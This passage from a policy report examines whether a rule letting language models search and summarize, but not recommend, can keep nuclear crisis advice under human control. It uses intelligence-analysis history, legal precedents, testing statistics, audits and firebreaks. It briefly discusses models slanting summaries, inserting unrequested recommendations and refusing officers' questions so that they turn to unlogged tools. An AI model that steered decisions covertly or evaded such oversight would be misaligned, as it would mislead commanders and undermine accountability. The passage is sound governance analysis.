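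A fairly simple experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers could give GLM and ERNIE, which were at opposite ends of the benchmark's range, the same twenty invented reports and ask each model for a neutral one-page summary. Experienced officers who didn't know which model had written their summary would then decide whether to raise the alert, and another group would decide from the full reports. If GLM's readers raised the alert more often than ERNIE's, a ban on recommendations would leave at least part of the models' leaning in place. If both models' readers made similar decisions to each other and to the officers who read the full reports, the ban would achieve most of what its supporters want.

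## How intelligence services, courts and regulators separate informing from advising

Nobody has yet run that experiment, but several institutions have tried to separate information from advice. Intelligence services have asked this of their analysts since the 1940s. More recently, lawmakers and judges have applied similar distinctions to software that scores borrowers, advises doctors or prepares files for officials. Nobody wrote these rules for nuclear crises, and none of them puts the boundary between search and summary on one side and recommendation on the other.

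### The convention that analysts inform

The U.S. Intelligence Community, the group of agencies that includes the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), says on its website that it "does not make policy recommendations". Sherman Kent made the classic case for this practice in a 1949 book. According to *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949*, by the CIA veteran Davis, Kent wanted analysts to stand behind policymakers "with the book open at the right page" and point out facts they were neglecting. On request, analysts could also "analyze alternative courses without indicating choice". His rule therefore allowed assessments and lists of options, both of which the functional line leaves unsettled.

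Kent wanted analysts kept separate from policy officials mainly to protect their objectivity. He believed that analysts who worked for a policy official would bend their findings to fit the official's wishes and fears. He thought good management could solve other problems, such as bosses who kept analysts busy with trivia, but not this one. After the Second World War, the State Department split his research staff among its regional policy offices, and he resigned over it in 1946.

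He also thought that analysts understood foreign countries, while policymakers understood American politics and had to weigh foreign and domestic concerns together. Later he added that an intelligence service loses officials' trust if it tries too hard to influence policy. It comes to seem "just another policy voice, and an unwanted one", and officials stop listening to it.

Kent's sharpest critic was Willmoore Kendall, a political philosopher who had briefly run the CIA's Latin American branch. In a 1949 review, Kendall complained that Kent's analysts treated events as "a tape all printed up inside a machine" and told the planners how it read. He wanted them to identify what the United States could change. For example, they should list the factors that would decide whether Charles de Gaulle took power in France, and how outsiders could affect each one, rather than predict the date. He also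 argued that the most important part of the job was communicating the knowledge that shapes the "pictures" in leaders' heads. If he was right, informing leaders gives analysts more power than advising them does.

The CIA has changed its position on how close analysis should come to policy advice. In the 1960s and 1970s most analysts sided with Kent, who warned a colleague that those who spent time with policymakers would "serve power rather than truth". In the 1980s Robert Gates, then head of CIA analysis, wanted every assessment to spell out its implications for US policy and, ideally, identify an opportunity or a threat. Analysts who objected cited Kent. Davis thinks the two doctrines are compatible, and that an analyst could join a policy office for a day or a year as long as nobody presented that work as an intelligence assessment. A 2023 paper from fp21 considers placing analysts and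 policymakers permanently in the same offices.

The standards now in force don't settle the argument. *Analytic Standards* (Intelligence Community Directive 203), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence in 2015, doesn't expressly ban recommendations, though it forbids shaping analysis for "advocacy of a particular audience, agenda, or policy viewpoint". But it requires analysts to address "factors affecting opportunities for action", much as Gates wanted, and not to avoid difficult judgments for fear of being wrong, so an analyst who only summarized would be breaking the directive.

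The agencies enforce the standards internally, mostly after reports are finished. Each agency trains its analysts every year and grades a selection of finished reports against the standards. An ombuds, an independent official who handles complaints, can look into claims of bias or political pressure. According to the U.S. Intelligence Community, ODNI reviews hundreds of reports a year, surveys thousands of analysts and managers, interviews hundreds of senior readers and reports the results to Congress. The directive lists no penalties. The standards cover whether the text describes its sources, explains its uncertainty and considers other explanations, but not whether the report influenced its reader's decision.

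### The Gulf of Tonkin

On 2 August 1964 North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer *Maddox*. Two nights later the *Maddox* and a second destroyer reported another attack, and President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnamese naval bases. Congress then passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, which let him widen the war without further approval. In *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, published in the NSA's classified journal in 2001, Hanyok concluded from the agency's files that the second attack never happened.

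The trouble began with an intercepted order telling three North Vietnamese boats to make ready for military operations. It named no target, and the Vietnamese phrase for "military operations" can also mean a long movement or voyage. American Marines listening at Phu Bai, in South Vietnam, sent it out as an urgent warning of a possible operation against the American destroyers. Navy listeners in the Philippines translated the same order as being about refuelling a damaged boat. They gave it a priority two levels lower, so their version came out about two hours after the destroyers had stopped shooting. According to Hanyok, the boats were busy with salvage that night, and one of the three was under tow. Captain John Herrick, who commanded the patrol, did not know that the attack in the warning was the Marines' interpretation, and he treated it as an intercepted plan.

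A second translation was the administration's best evidence that the attack had taken place. The Navy's listeners reported a North Vietnamese message about sacrificing "two comrades", but NSA's version changed this to two ships. NSA also joined the message to a separate one and left out the times attached to it, which would have shown that it was written at about the time the destroyers opened fire, or earlier. To readers in Washington it looked like a report on a battle that had just ended. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and the military chiefs relied on five pieces of evidence to conclude that the attack had happened, and two of them came from this document.

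The translation can't have prompted the decision to strike, because Johnson had approved retaliation by 2:00 p.m. Washington time and NSA didn't issue the translation until 2:33. But before the bombers took off that night, it appeared to resolve doubts about the action. Herrick had already reported that the action left many doubts and that his ship had never positively identified a boat, and the admiral in charge of all US forces in the Pacific had told the Pentagon that many of the reported torpedoes looked doubtful.

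Later summaries repeated the error. NSA defended the official account with fifteen intercept reports, but Hanyok found 122 relevant ones. He estimates that the agency kept nearly 90% of the available material out of its summaries and final report, and he says the omitted material showed what the boats were really doing. He attributes this to individuals at NSA who wanted to support the Navy's claim and passed on what fitted it, rather than to a conspiracy.

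NSA published a rebuttal alongside the declassified files, *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005) by Louis Giles, its director of policy and records. Giles accepts that no attack occurred and finds the argument about the merged messages convincing, but he denies that anyone skewed or withheld evidence. He says that NSA sent all its intercepts to the CIA and the Pentagon, that officials knew about the doubt over "comrades", and that McNamara later testified that the intercepts were "not the deciding factor". Hanyok (2006) answered him in the same journal with *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"*.

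Their dispute is mainly about intent and who received what. Those questions matter less for a language model, which can be slanted without anyone intending it. If Giles is right, the episode is in one way more worrying, because access to the full record did not protect hurried readers from a bad translation. An NSA manager told him that officials had asked for all the intercepts so they could do their own analysis.

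None of these reports recommended an air strike. Choosing between "comrades" and "ships" was translation, and producing the merged document and the fifteen reports was selection and summary. The functional line would permit all of it. Only the Marines' warning went further, because it included an assessment and an urgent label. Ray Cline, then a deputy director of the CIA, recalled that officials had orders "to give the facts with no elaboration on the nature of the evidence". Following that order meant leaving out doubts about the evidence, which Johnson most needed to hear, and a model confined to facts could do the same.

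### The briefings before the Iraq war

In March 2005 a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, explained why US agencies had wrongly believed that Iraq had chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs. Some of its strongest criticism concerned the President's Daily Brief, a set of short articles that the CIA prepared each morning. In the letter to President George W. Bush that accompanied its report, the commission faulted the briefings for "attention-grabbing headlines and repetition of questionable data" (WMD Commission).

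The details show several ways a summary can mislead. Titles were sometimes more alarming than the articles. Articles attributed a claim to several sources when it rested very heavily on one. Information from a known fabricator stayed in use months after a formal notice about him. Writers sometimes dismissed contrary evidence as a cover story without justifying the claim. The WMD Commission concluded that the briefings probably "conveyed a greater sense of certainty" than the evidence warranted.

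It also described a feedback loop in which a senior official reads an item and asks a follow-up question, and the answer goes out as another item in the same format. Other officials then see a run of articles on one subject and assume it is important, when the volume may reflect one person's curiosity. A model that answered the officer's questions during a crisis and also drafted the daily summary could set off the same loop much faster, because each answer would take so little effort to produce.

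The main estimate on Iraq, from October 2002, ran to 90 pages, almost twice the usual length. The commission thought this length suggested plentiful evidence and encouraged officials to rely on the summary at the front, which had fewer caveats. Officials who had already read months of confident items in the daily briefings may also have taken the estimate to be more certain than it was meant to be.

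Critics thought the commission had been too easy on politicians. The New York Sun's editorial *The Robb-Silberman Report* stressed that the commission had found no evidence of political pressure on the assessments. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) objected that the commission's report ignored a lawsuit in which a CIA analyst said that his superiors had told him to falsify his reporting. But Carnegie also quoted the commission's remark that the daily reports seemed to be "selling" intelligence to keep the president interested. The writers of those reports may simply have wanted to hold his attention, and Kent's warning to resist a boss who wants a particular answer does not cover that motive.

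How far the briefings changed Bush's mind is unknown. The White House (2005) pointed to the commission's finding that the intelligence in them was not "markedly different" from what Congress received. But the commission had also said that the briefings' headlines and "drumbeat of repetition" gave the impression of many corroborating reports when there were very few sources.

It recommended changes in format, with plain topic labels such as "North Korea-Nuclear" in place of headlines and a fair account of disagreements among agencies in the daily product itself. An agency could require both of a model. The plain labels are in some tension with the current directive, which instructs analysts to put a clear main message up front. A reader with two minutes needs that message, but it is also the sentence most likely to claim more than the evidence supports.

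### What the convention still protects

The convention is still useful despite both failures. It leaves the weighing of harms to someone who has to answer for it, and it gives officials who disagree about policy a common set of facts. Davis calls this a level playing field, and adds that a service with some independence can keep the trust of Congress. The convention also makes doubt easier to admit, because an analyst who has publicly urged an air strike has a reason to defend the intelligence behind it. Some NSA analysts in 1964 were unsure about the second attack from the start. They might have found it even harder to voice those doubts if their agency had also recommended the bombing, though nobody can test that.

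Besides not giving advice, intelligence analysts must describe their sources, separate evidence from judgment and report disagreement, and they work for an organization separate from the officials they serve. A rule that lets a language model search and summarize but not recommend copies the ban on advice and leaves out the other duties. The rule would fit the intelligence convention best if the model's summary went to an analyst who was bound by those duties and added the judgments in her own name. If the summary goes straight from the model to the commander, none of those duties applies to it.

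### A credit score as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and laws that authorize such decisions. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give her own view and contest the decision.

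SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay and sends it to lenders. A woman identified as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her, and she asked SCHUFA what it was based on. According to the CJEU's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), SCHUFA told her the score and the broad method but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only sent information to its partners, who made the actual decisions. Supporters of the functional line would similarly say that a model that summarizes only supplies information and that its users make the decisions.

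The German court that heard her case saw that if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring. The lender would have to explain it but couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had reached the number. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) agreed that treating the score as a "preparatory act" would risk circumvention of Article 22. It noted that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. It therefore held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

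People enforce this rule by complaining, which can take years. OQ went to the regional data protection authority in October 2018, and it rejected her request in June 2020. The CJEU ruled in December 2023 and returned the case to the German court to decide whether an exemption in national law still permits the scoring, as the law firm Michalsons explains.

The ruling succeeded in looking past labels. A probability is an assessment in this report's terms, but the Court was willing to treat it as a decision because of what the recipient did with it. Applying the same reasoning to the officer's page would mean checking how often the commander's choice follows the summary, whatever the model's instructions forbid.

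"Draws strongly" is hard to apply, though, because a bank can follow a score often without being much influenced by it. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of every 100 applicants with a low score, and so follows the score "in almost all cases". If it would have refused 90 of them anyway on their income and debts, the score accounts for five refusals. If it would have refused only 20, the score accounts for 75. This decision shift can be measured only by finding out what the bank would have done without the score. A reliance test also can't be settled in advance, since one commander might rely heavily on a page that another barely reads.

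### Software that advises doctors

US medical law, by contrast, permits software to make recommendations under certain conditions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software, but in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 Congress excluded some decision software from the definition of a device. The exclusion, in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, covers software that displays or analyzes medical information and supports or provides recommendations to a health professional. It does not cover software that analyzes medical images or certain signals from diagnostic equipment. The central condition is that the professional can "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that the maker does not intend her to rely primarily on it.

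A narrower exclusion next to it covers software that stores, transfers or displays test results, unless its maker intends it to interpret or analyze them. Congress drew something close to the functional line here, but put it at interpretation, well before recommendation. By that standard, a one-page summary of several hundred reports may well do more than display them.

In its 2022 guidance the FDA read the main exclusion strictly. Software could list treatment options, even in order of priority, but giving a single specific diagnosis, a treatment directive or a risk score for a particular disease would make it a device. The FDA also denied the exclusion to software for time-critical decisions, partly because of automation bias, since a person in a hurry has too little time to consider other information. So that clinicians could review the software's output, the FDA wanted developers to explain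 in plain language how the software works, what data and studies support it, and what is missing or unusual in the patient's data.

Software that fails the test generally needs the FDA's authorization before sale. But developers make the first judgment, and the FDA may not review it until later. If the FDA finds that an excluded kind of software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, it can bring that software back under regulation. The test depends mainly on how the maker designs and describes the product, so a hospital could use a fully documented program even if its doctors never open the documentation. In Warren and colleagues' experiment on disputed claims, people used the source documents less when the AI also supplied a fluent explanation.

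The ban on single recommendations lasted about three years. In its January 2026 revision, the FDA said that it did not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives one recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, provided that the software meets the other conditions. Under the earlier rule, a developer with one sensible treatment to suggest could comply by adding a poor one. A nuclear rule that allowed lists of options but not recommendations would create the same incentive to add poor options. For example, an officer might be shown "disperse the bombers" and "do nothing" alongside an option that no commander would consider.

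Independent review looks more useful for nuclear advice than the rule about form. It would let the officer see a recommendation only if she could check its grounds, and the same test would suit a summary equally well. But in a crisis she would not meet the FDA's condition on time, because she has twenty minutes and several hundred reports to read. A strict reading of the medical standard would keep the model's advice from her and cast doubt on any summary she had no time to check.

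### Preparatory tasks in the EU AI Act

The wording of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to the functional line. The Act imposes duties such as risk management and human oversight on "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, policing, migration and the courts. Article 6(3) exempts a system in those fields if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exemption covers systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing human review, or do preparatory work for an assessment.

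Recital 53, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, gives examples of preparatory tasks, including indexing, searching, processing text and speech, and translating initial documents. The lawmakers expected the output of such tools to have very little effect on the assessment that follows. The functional line rests on this assumption, which they applied to whole categories of software without asking anyone to measure the effect. The search for "attack preparations" in the earlier example of 400 reports would count as preparatory, even though it left out eight of the ten reports that pointed to an exercise.

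The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, which is always high-risk. Profiling, as the GDPR defines it, includes automated processing of personal data to predict someone's behavior or reliability. A tool that condensed intercepts into an assessment of what a foreign leader is likely to do would come close to that definition. The Act does not cover such a tool, because it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, but the profiling rule shows which kind of output worried the lawmakers.

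The EU's AI Act is less consistent about the courts. It lists as high-risk any system that helps judges research and interpret facts and law. A tool that searches a court's files might therefore be high-risk as research or exempt as a preparatory task. The provider makes the first decision and, under the Act as adopted, had to document its reasons and register the system if it claimed the exemption. Authorities can overrule the provider, and can fine it if it misclassified its product to escape the rules. The duties for high-risk systems in these fields have not yet taken effect, so there is no evidence yet of whether this works.

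If these rules covered the officer's model, they would sort its output differently.

| Output | Intelligence convention | US clinical software, as the FDA read the law in 2022 | AI Act exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, translation | Allowed | Probably excluded from device rules | Covered |
| Summary | Allowed | Unclear, if condensing counts as interpreting | Probably covered |
| Assessment | Expected | A specific diagnosis or risk score makes it a device | Doubtful; never covered if it profiles a person |
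| Option list | Allowed on request | Excluded if the user can review the basis, even when ranked | Probably not covered |
| Single recommendation | Forbidden | Makes it a device (relaxed in 2026 where only one option is appropriate) | Not covered |

The table omits the SCHUFA test because that test could apply to any of these outputs, depending on how heavily the reader relied on them. The Court applied it to a probability, though, and the FDA and the AI Act are also strict about assessments. Assessments are welcome only under the intelligence convention, which relies on trained people who sign their work. The functional line doesn't cover assessments, the outputs that the rules for software treat most carefully.

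### What does not carry over to a nuclear crisis

Secrecy weakens every form of enforcement that depends on outsiders. OQ knew that a lender had turned her down, and she could take SCHUFA's supervisor to court. If a summary misled a commander, nobody outside a small group would know. Hanyok's study appeared 37 years after the events it describes and stayed classified for more than four years after that. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records, cites a New York Times report that senior NSA officials feared comparisons with the intelligence on Iraq. The reviews and complaints procedure under the intelligence directive would work better for nuclear advice, because the people who run them already have access to secrets.

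The rarity of nuclear crises is harder to work around. A court can learn what a bank usually does with low-scoring applicants because there are thousands of them, and a developer can test medical software on past patients. Nuclear crises are too few and too unlike one another for anyone to say that a commander follows the summary "in almost all cases". Exercises could supply more cases, but officers may read a summary differently when they know that no war can follow.

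Independent review also depends on the reader having time to check the basis of what she has been told, and a leader who has to respond before missiles land would have only a few minutes. In August 1964 Washington had most of a day and still acted on the mistake. Herrick's doubts reached his superiors within about an hour of the end of the supposed battle, and the bombers did not take off until that night.

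The European rules also depend on the affected person being able to object afterward. She can demand human review, and a court can order the lender to start over. If a president disperses the bombers because of a misleading page, he can recall them the next morning, but by then the other side may have raised its own alert. The people this endangers had no say in the decision and cannot challenge it in court.

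## Writing a rule and checking that it is kept

The functional line names three things a language model may do and one it may not, so whoever drafts the rule has to decide which uses in between to allow. The drafters may not know enough to do this. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports on a roundtable of more than 60 people from government, industry and research. Participants observed that policymakers often don't understand current models in enough detail to write precise rules, and that developers often don't understand nuclear operations well enough to anticipate how their systems would behave there.

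### Five designs

A drafter could build the rule in at least five ways.

- A list of permitted tasks: the model may search, translate and summarize, and nothing else.
- A ban on certain outputs: the model may do anything except rank or endorse actions.
- A test of effect: the model may produce a type of output only if experiments show that it hardly changes what readers decide, for instance by no more than 5 percentage points.
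- Disclosure: the model may write anything, but every passage it wrote carries a label all the way to the last reader.
- Exclusion from the final briefing: staff may use the model as they like, but none of its text may appear in what the president, or the commander who advises him, finally hears or reads.

The functional line permits search and summary, as in the first design, and forbids recommendation, as in the second. It doesn't settle whether ranked alerts, assessments and option lists are allowed. A list of permitted uses alone would forbid them because it doesn't mention them, and a ban on recommendation alone would allow them for the same reason.

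Shanahan expects that with AI agents, programs that carry out a series of actions with little supervision, enforcing prohibitions will be far harder than directing the agents to specific tasks. He considers both necessary, but the difference is a reason to prefer a list of permitted uses. People will want to lengthen that list. The Federation of American Scientists counts imagery triage, in which software picks the pictures an analyst sees first, among the lower-risk uses, although triage is a kind of prioritization. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that AI can improve planning as long as people keep the critical judgments. But adding "planning" to the list would also allow AI to produce lists of options.

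Shanahan's proposal covers only assessments that support nuclear courses of action. The disclosure design is broader because it would label every model-written input, including a paragraph that an analyst produced with a model and a planner later copied into a briefing.

### The same six outputs under each design

In the week the commander considers whether to disperse the bombers, the model produces six outputs. The table gives the result for each under each design.

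| Output | Permitted tasks | Banned outputs | Test of effect | Disclosure | No model text in final briefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An embassy cable, fetched by number | Allowed | Allowed | Passes, since the model chose nothing | Allowed; no label, since a person wrote it | Allowed |
| A translated message from the other side's defense minister | Allowed | Allowed | Unknown until tested | Allowed with a label | Not allowed; a linguist must translate it again |
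| A five-line summary of the day's reports | Allowed | Allowed | Fails if the shift is above 5 points | Allowed with a label | Not allowed, but an officer may rewrite it |
| A ranked alert list | Not allowed | Allowed | Unknown until tested | Allowed with a label | Not allowed, but staff may already have acted on it |
| An option list | Not allowed | Allowed | Unknown until tested | Allowed with a label | Not allowed |
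| "Dispersing the bombers would be proportionate" | Allowed only if a source document says it | Disputed | Unknown until tested | Allowed with a label | Not allowed |

All five designs allow the model to fetch the cable, but they differ on every other case. If the officer had asked a question instead of giving a number, the model would have chosen which cables she saw. Four of the designs would still allow the result because a person wrote every word of it, and only the fifth, the test of effect, could detect that the model had made a selection.

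The last row is the hardest to classify. Calling an action "proportionate" doesn't tell anyone to take it, and a lawyer could read the sentence as an assessment, because proportionality is a condition that a response must meet under the law of self-defense. But the sentence expresses approval of one action and doesn't mention the others, and a commander looking for support will find it there. Adding evaluative words to the ban would stop the model from reporting that the other side's foreign minister had called his own deployment proportionate.

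Calling a response proportionate also makes a claim about the facts, because a response has to be proportionate to something. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), a classic book on nuclear strategy, Schelling discusses the American reprisal for the reported attacks in the Gulf of Tonkin, which President Johnson called a "limited and fitting" response. Schelling writes, in a passage quoted at length in Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), that all but one of the 33 members of two Senate committees agreed that the United States could not have done less and should not have done more. The second reported attack never happened. The senators may have judged well how the response fit the reported attacks, but the word "fitting" gave them no reason to ask whether the reports were true.

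### What each design misses and what it costs

A list of permitted tasks that leaves out ranking can cause the officer to miss a warning. Suppose one of her 400 reports is an intercepted order to fuel missiles, and she can read only 20. If she reads them in the order they arrived, she has about a 5% chance of seeing the intercept. If a ranked list would put it in the top 20 nine times in ten, the rule lowers her chance from 90% to about 5%. She may still search, but she will find the intercept only if she thinks to ask about fuelling. The list also doesn't restrict what a summary conveys through its order and emphasis.

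A ban on recommendations causes less delay, because a second program can screen each page before the officer sees it. But the program will block some pages by mistake. If it blocks 2% of harmless pages and the staff request 200 such pages a day, four a day will be lost or held until someone releases them. It is likely to block an accurate translation of an ultimatum, because "withdraw your bombers within two days" resembles a recommendation. The ban also doesn't cover a label such as "preparing", which can influence a leader as much as the recommendation "raise the alert".

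In principle the test of effect catches what the first two designs miss, because it ignores the form of the output. However, it takes months, and testers have to repeat it for each new version of the model. Its results also apply only to a kind of page, not to the particular page in front of the officer. And a good summary could fail it. If most readers of the full record overlook the fuelling order on page 300, a summary that opens with it will produce a large shift by correcting that oversight.

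Labelling model-written text takes seconds and doesn't restrict how models are used, but labels get lost, and they become less informative as they become common. If a passage goes through three people who each keep the label 90% of the time, the label reaches the commander in about 73% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Once most staff papers contain some model text, nearly every page will have a label, and the labels will no longer help the commander tell pages apart. Warnings about old intelligence reportedly became routine in a similar way before the Minab strike. The commander may also discount a true warning because it is labelled as model-written. A more detailed label would help. If it showed that a model had written the passage from reports 14, 22 and 31 and that nobody had checked it, he could at least ask to see those reports.

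Excluding model text from the final briefing causes the most delay during the crisis itself. If a linguist translates 300 words an hour, a 1,500-word speech takes five hours, or one hour if five linguists divide it, though their wording won't quite match. An officer can also follow the rule without achieving much, because rewriting the model's summary in her own words keeps its choices about what to include. But an inspector has only one short document to check, and a named person answers for every sentence in it.

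A headquarters could combine the designs by permitting a short list of tasks, labeling model text with the reports behind it, and testing each new version before use. Most of that work happens in peacetime. Rewriting a briefing by hand takes hours during a crisis, when time is short, so that requirement needs a stronger justification than the others.

### A test of decision shift

A rule that sets a limit needs a way to measure whether the limit is kept. The obvious measure is how much decisions differ between people who read a model's output and people who read the full record.

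In a hypothetical test, researchers write a crisis scenario with several hundred reports and recruit 200 officers. They randomly assign 100 to read the full record, with as much time as they need, and 100 to read a model's summary. Twenty-two officers raise the alert after reading the full record and 35 after reading the summary, a difference of 13 percentage points.

Chance alone could produce part of that gap, since another 200 officers would have split a little differently. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary from one test to the next, is

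√(0.22 × 0.78 / 100 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 100) ≈ 0.063

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 12.4 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 1 to 25 points. The summary probably influenced some decisions, but the test can't distinguish a trivial effect from one that changes a quarter of them. If the true shift were 13 points, a repeat test of the same size would reach statistical significance only slightly more than half the time.

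A rule with a 5-point limit would need a much larger test. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real shift (its power). For a change from 22% to 27%, n is roughly 1,150, so two groups would need about 2,300 officers. The United States has fewer than 1,000 active generals and admirals in all specialties, and the people who might join an emergency conference, counting deputies, probably number a few dozen.

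The wording of the limit matters as much as the number in it. Suppose 22 officers in each group raise the alert in a second test, so the measured shift is zero. The interval still runs from about −11 to +11 points. If the rule allows any summary for which testers found "no significant shift", almost any summary will pass a small test. If the rule instead requires the whole interval to lie within 5 points of zero, no summary can pass a small test, so the agency that wants the tool has a reason to pay for a larger one.

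A single figure can also miss changes in officers' decisions. A summary could persuade 20 officers in 100 to raise the alert and another 20 not to, and the net shift would be zero even though 40 decisions had changed. Summaries could exaggerate the danger in one scenario and understate it in another, and the average would look harmless. Testers would therefore have to report each scenario separately. They also know whether an attack was coming, because they invent the scenarios, so they can count wrong decisions as well as changed ones.

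The full record is the right standard for accuracy, but an officer with twenty minutes can't read it all. Without the model, she would have a colleague's summary or whatever raw documents she managed to open. If a third group had only the raw documents and twenty minutes, and 33 of them raised the alert, then hurried reading alone would account for 11 points of the difference, and the model's summary would add just 2. Opponents of strict limits would want that third group in every test, and they would be right, because without it the rule compares the model with a standard nobody could meet in the crisis.

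### Testing without enough generals

Researchers can use fewer officers if each one judges many scenarios, half from summaries and half from full records. If 120 officers each judge 20 scenarios, the test yields 2,400 decisions, about as many as the formula requires, and each officer's general caution or boldness largely cancels out. But one person's decisions aren't independent, and twenty scenarios are a small sample of possible crises. The test would also take a lot of each officer's time. If a full record takes three hours to read, ten of them take 30 hours, which is most of a working week.

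The testers could also manage with fewer people by asking each officer how likely they would be to recommend raising the alert, on a scale from 0 to 100. If the answers typically vary by about 25 points around their average, detecting a 5-point difference would take around 390 people per group, a third of the earlier number. But a leader either raises the alert or doesn't, and a small average shift on the scale could change many decisions or none, depending on how close people were to their thresholds.

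Junior officers and military students are the most available substitutes for senior commanders, but the comparison of West Point cadets with the public suggests that one group's results may not apply to another. A senior commander has spent years both reading intelligence and having staff summarize it, so he might rely on a summary either more or less than a cadet does.

Exercises come closer to the real setting. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* recommends testing AI with human operators in conditions as near as possible to real use, such as when the operators are tired, distracted or under pressure. The roundtable also favored evaluating people and software together, not the model alone. For the officer, this would mean a test at the end of a night shift, with telephones ringing. Shanahan considers exercises and wargames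 "crucial, yet insufficient", because no simulation can capture the whole nuclear command enterprise in a real crisis.

A participant in early American crisis games told WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, that even after many games, players rarely came close to using nuclear weapons, though the organizers tried to force them into fairly aggressive action. A test that counted only launches would therefore record almost none. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% in the share of players who launch would take about 3,800 people per group. Smaller decisions, such as raising an alert or moving bombers, happen often enough to measure, and a summary is more likely to influence them.

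Language models could stand in for human readers at very low cost. In an afternoon, a laboratory could give the summary to a thousand simulated officers and the full record to another thousand. Nobody knows whether simulated officers would react as real ones do, so they would be best used as a first screen after each update. If the difference between the two groups' responses rose sharply, the testers would repeat the test with people.

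### "So what should we do?"

A rule like this one will probably be hardest to keep in ordinary conversation. The officer has her summary, the commander is due in four minutes, and she types "So what should we do?" The model declines. She then asks what a cautious commander would do, or what the arguments against waiting are, or what the United States did the last time these brigades moved. Each of these is arguably a request for information, but a competent answer to any of them would suggest an action. She needs to prepare for the commander, who will ask her the same question, and she may not be trying to evade the rule.

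If the model refuses these too, she can ask an approved chatbot on the next desk or an app on her phone, and nobody will have a record of what it wrote. A refusal that sends officers to unrecorded tools could leave a headquarters worse off than a logged recommendation would. It would be better to pair the refusal with a duty officer whose job is to discuss options and who is accountable for the answers.

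Even without such requests, some advice will get through. The older models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested turned descriptions into advice in roughly 2% of summaries. At that rate, a staff producing 50 summaries a day would get about one with an unrequested recommendation. Newer models may do better, but an auditor can find out only by reading the logs. If 1% of outputs break the rule, an auditor who reads 300 outputs chosen at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one violation.

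Software updates can also introduce recommendations. Commercial tools that summarize meetings commonly end with a list of action items, and a routine update could add the same feature to a tool that summarizes cables. A developer might see an item such as "Follow up with bomber wing on dispersal" as a small convenience, and each addition looks minor next to the one before. Commanders who receive options from Maven in a conventional war may also wonder why the nuclear version is so much less helpful.

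Schelling illustrated this process with a story that Anne-Marie Slaughter retells in the introduction to a recent edition of *Arms and Influence*. A parent forbids a child to go into the water. The child puts only his feet in and claims not to be "in" it. The parent gives way, and is soon calling to him not to swim out of sight.

People who dislike a limit can also weaken it deliberately. *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling's Nobel Prize lecture (2005), describes how John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, wanted to remove the taboo on nuclear weapons. Schelling suggests that someone with this aim will try to remove the taboo on occasions when it hardly matters, so that it won't be in the way later. An official who wants machine recommendations in nuclear advice could first introduce them for transport schedules or maintenance, where nobody would object, and cite the good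 results afterwards.

The Federation of American Scientists calls this problem function creep. It proposes explicit firebreaks, so that a tool brought in for support can't take on more sensitive decision functions without new review, testing and authorization. A headquarters could apply this by freezing the version of the model that passed the tests and treating every new feature as a new tool. Its software would then fall behind the models its staff use for everything else, and the frozen version might make errors that a newer one no longer makes.

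### What another state could see

Arms control agreements have mostly limited objects that inspectors can count, such as missiles and launchers. Inspectors can't count software in this way, and a state could run a permitted summarizer and a forbidden adviser on the same computer. Satellite photographs can show that a bomber has been dispersed, but not the text that persuaded a commander to disperse it.

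The Federation of American Scientists' memo warns that states may have no way to verify that humans control each other's nuclear weapons. Verifying how a summary reached a commander would require much more detail than verifying that a person gave the order. An article in War on the Rocks argues that keeping AI from controlling the weapons does little to prevent unintended launches. If that is right, the promises that are easiest to describe are not the ones that would help most.

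Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, proposes that military officials report regularly on their use of AI tools in nuclear operations, that independent auditors check their practice, and that governments hold technical talks on building automated firebreaks into command systems. The table shows what these and two other measures could reveal.

| Measure | What another state could learn | What would stay hidden |
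|---|---|---|
| Published rule | The wording, which it could cite in a complaint | Whether staff follow it |
| Regular official reports | Which tools a state admits to using | Tools it leaves out |
| Independent audit | Whether the logs of one system match the rule | Other systems, and anything typed on a private telephone |
| Technical talks on firebreaks | How engineers block a forbidden action | Whether the block is switched on in a crisis |
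| Shared test scenarios | How one model summarizes invented reports | Whether headquarters uses that model |

An audit would provide the most information, but outsiders would have to read the summaries, which reveal what a state knows about its rivals and how it found out. No nuclear power is likely to allow that. Auditors cleared by their own government could read the summaries instead, but a rival would then have to trust another country's officials.

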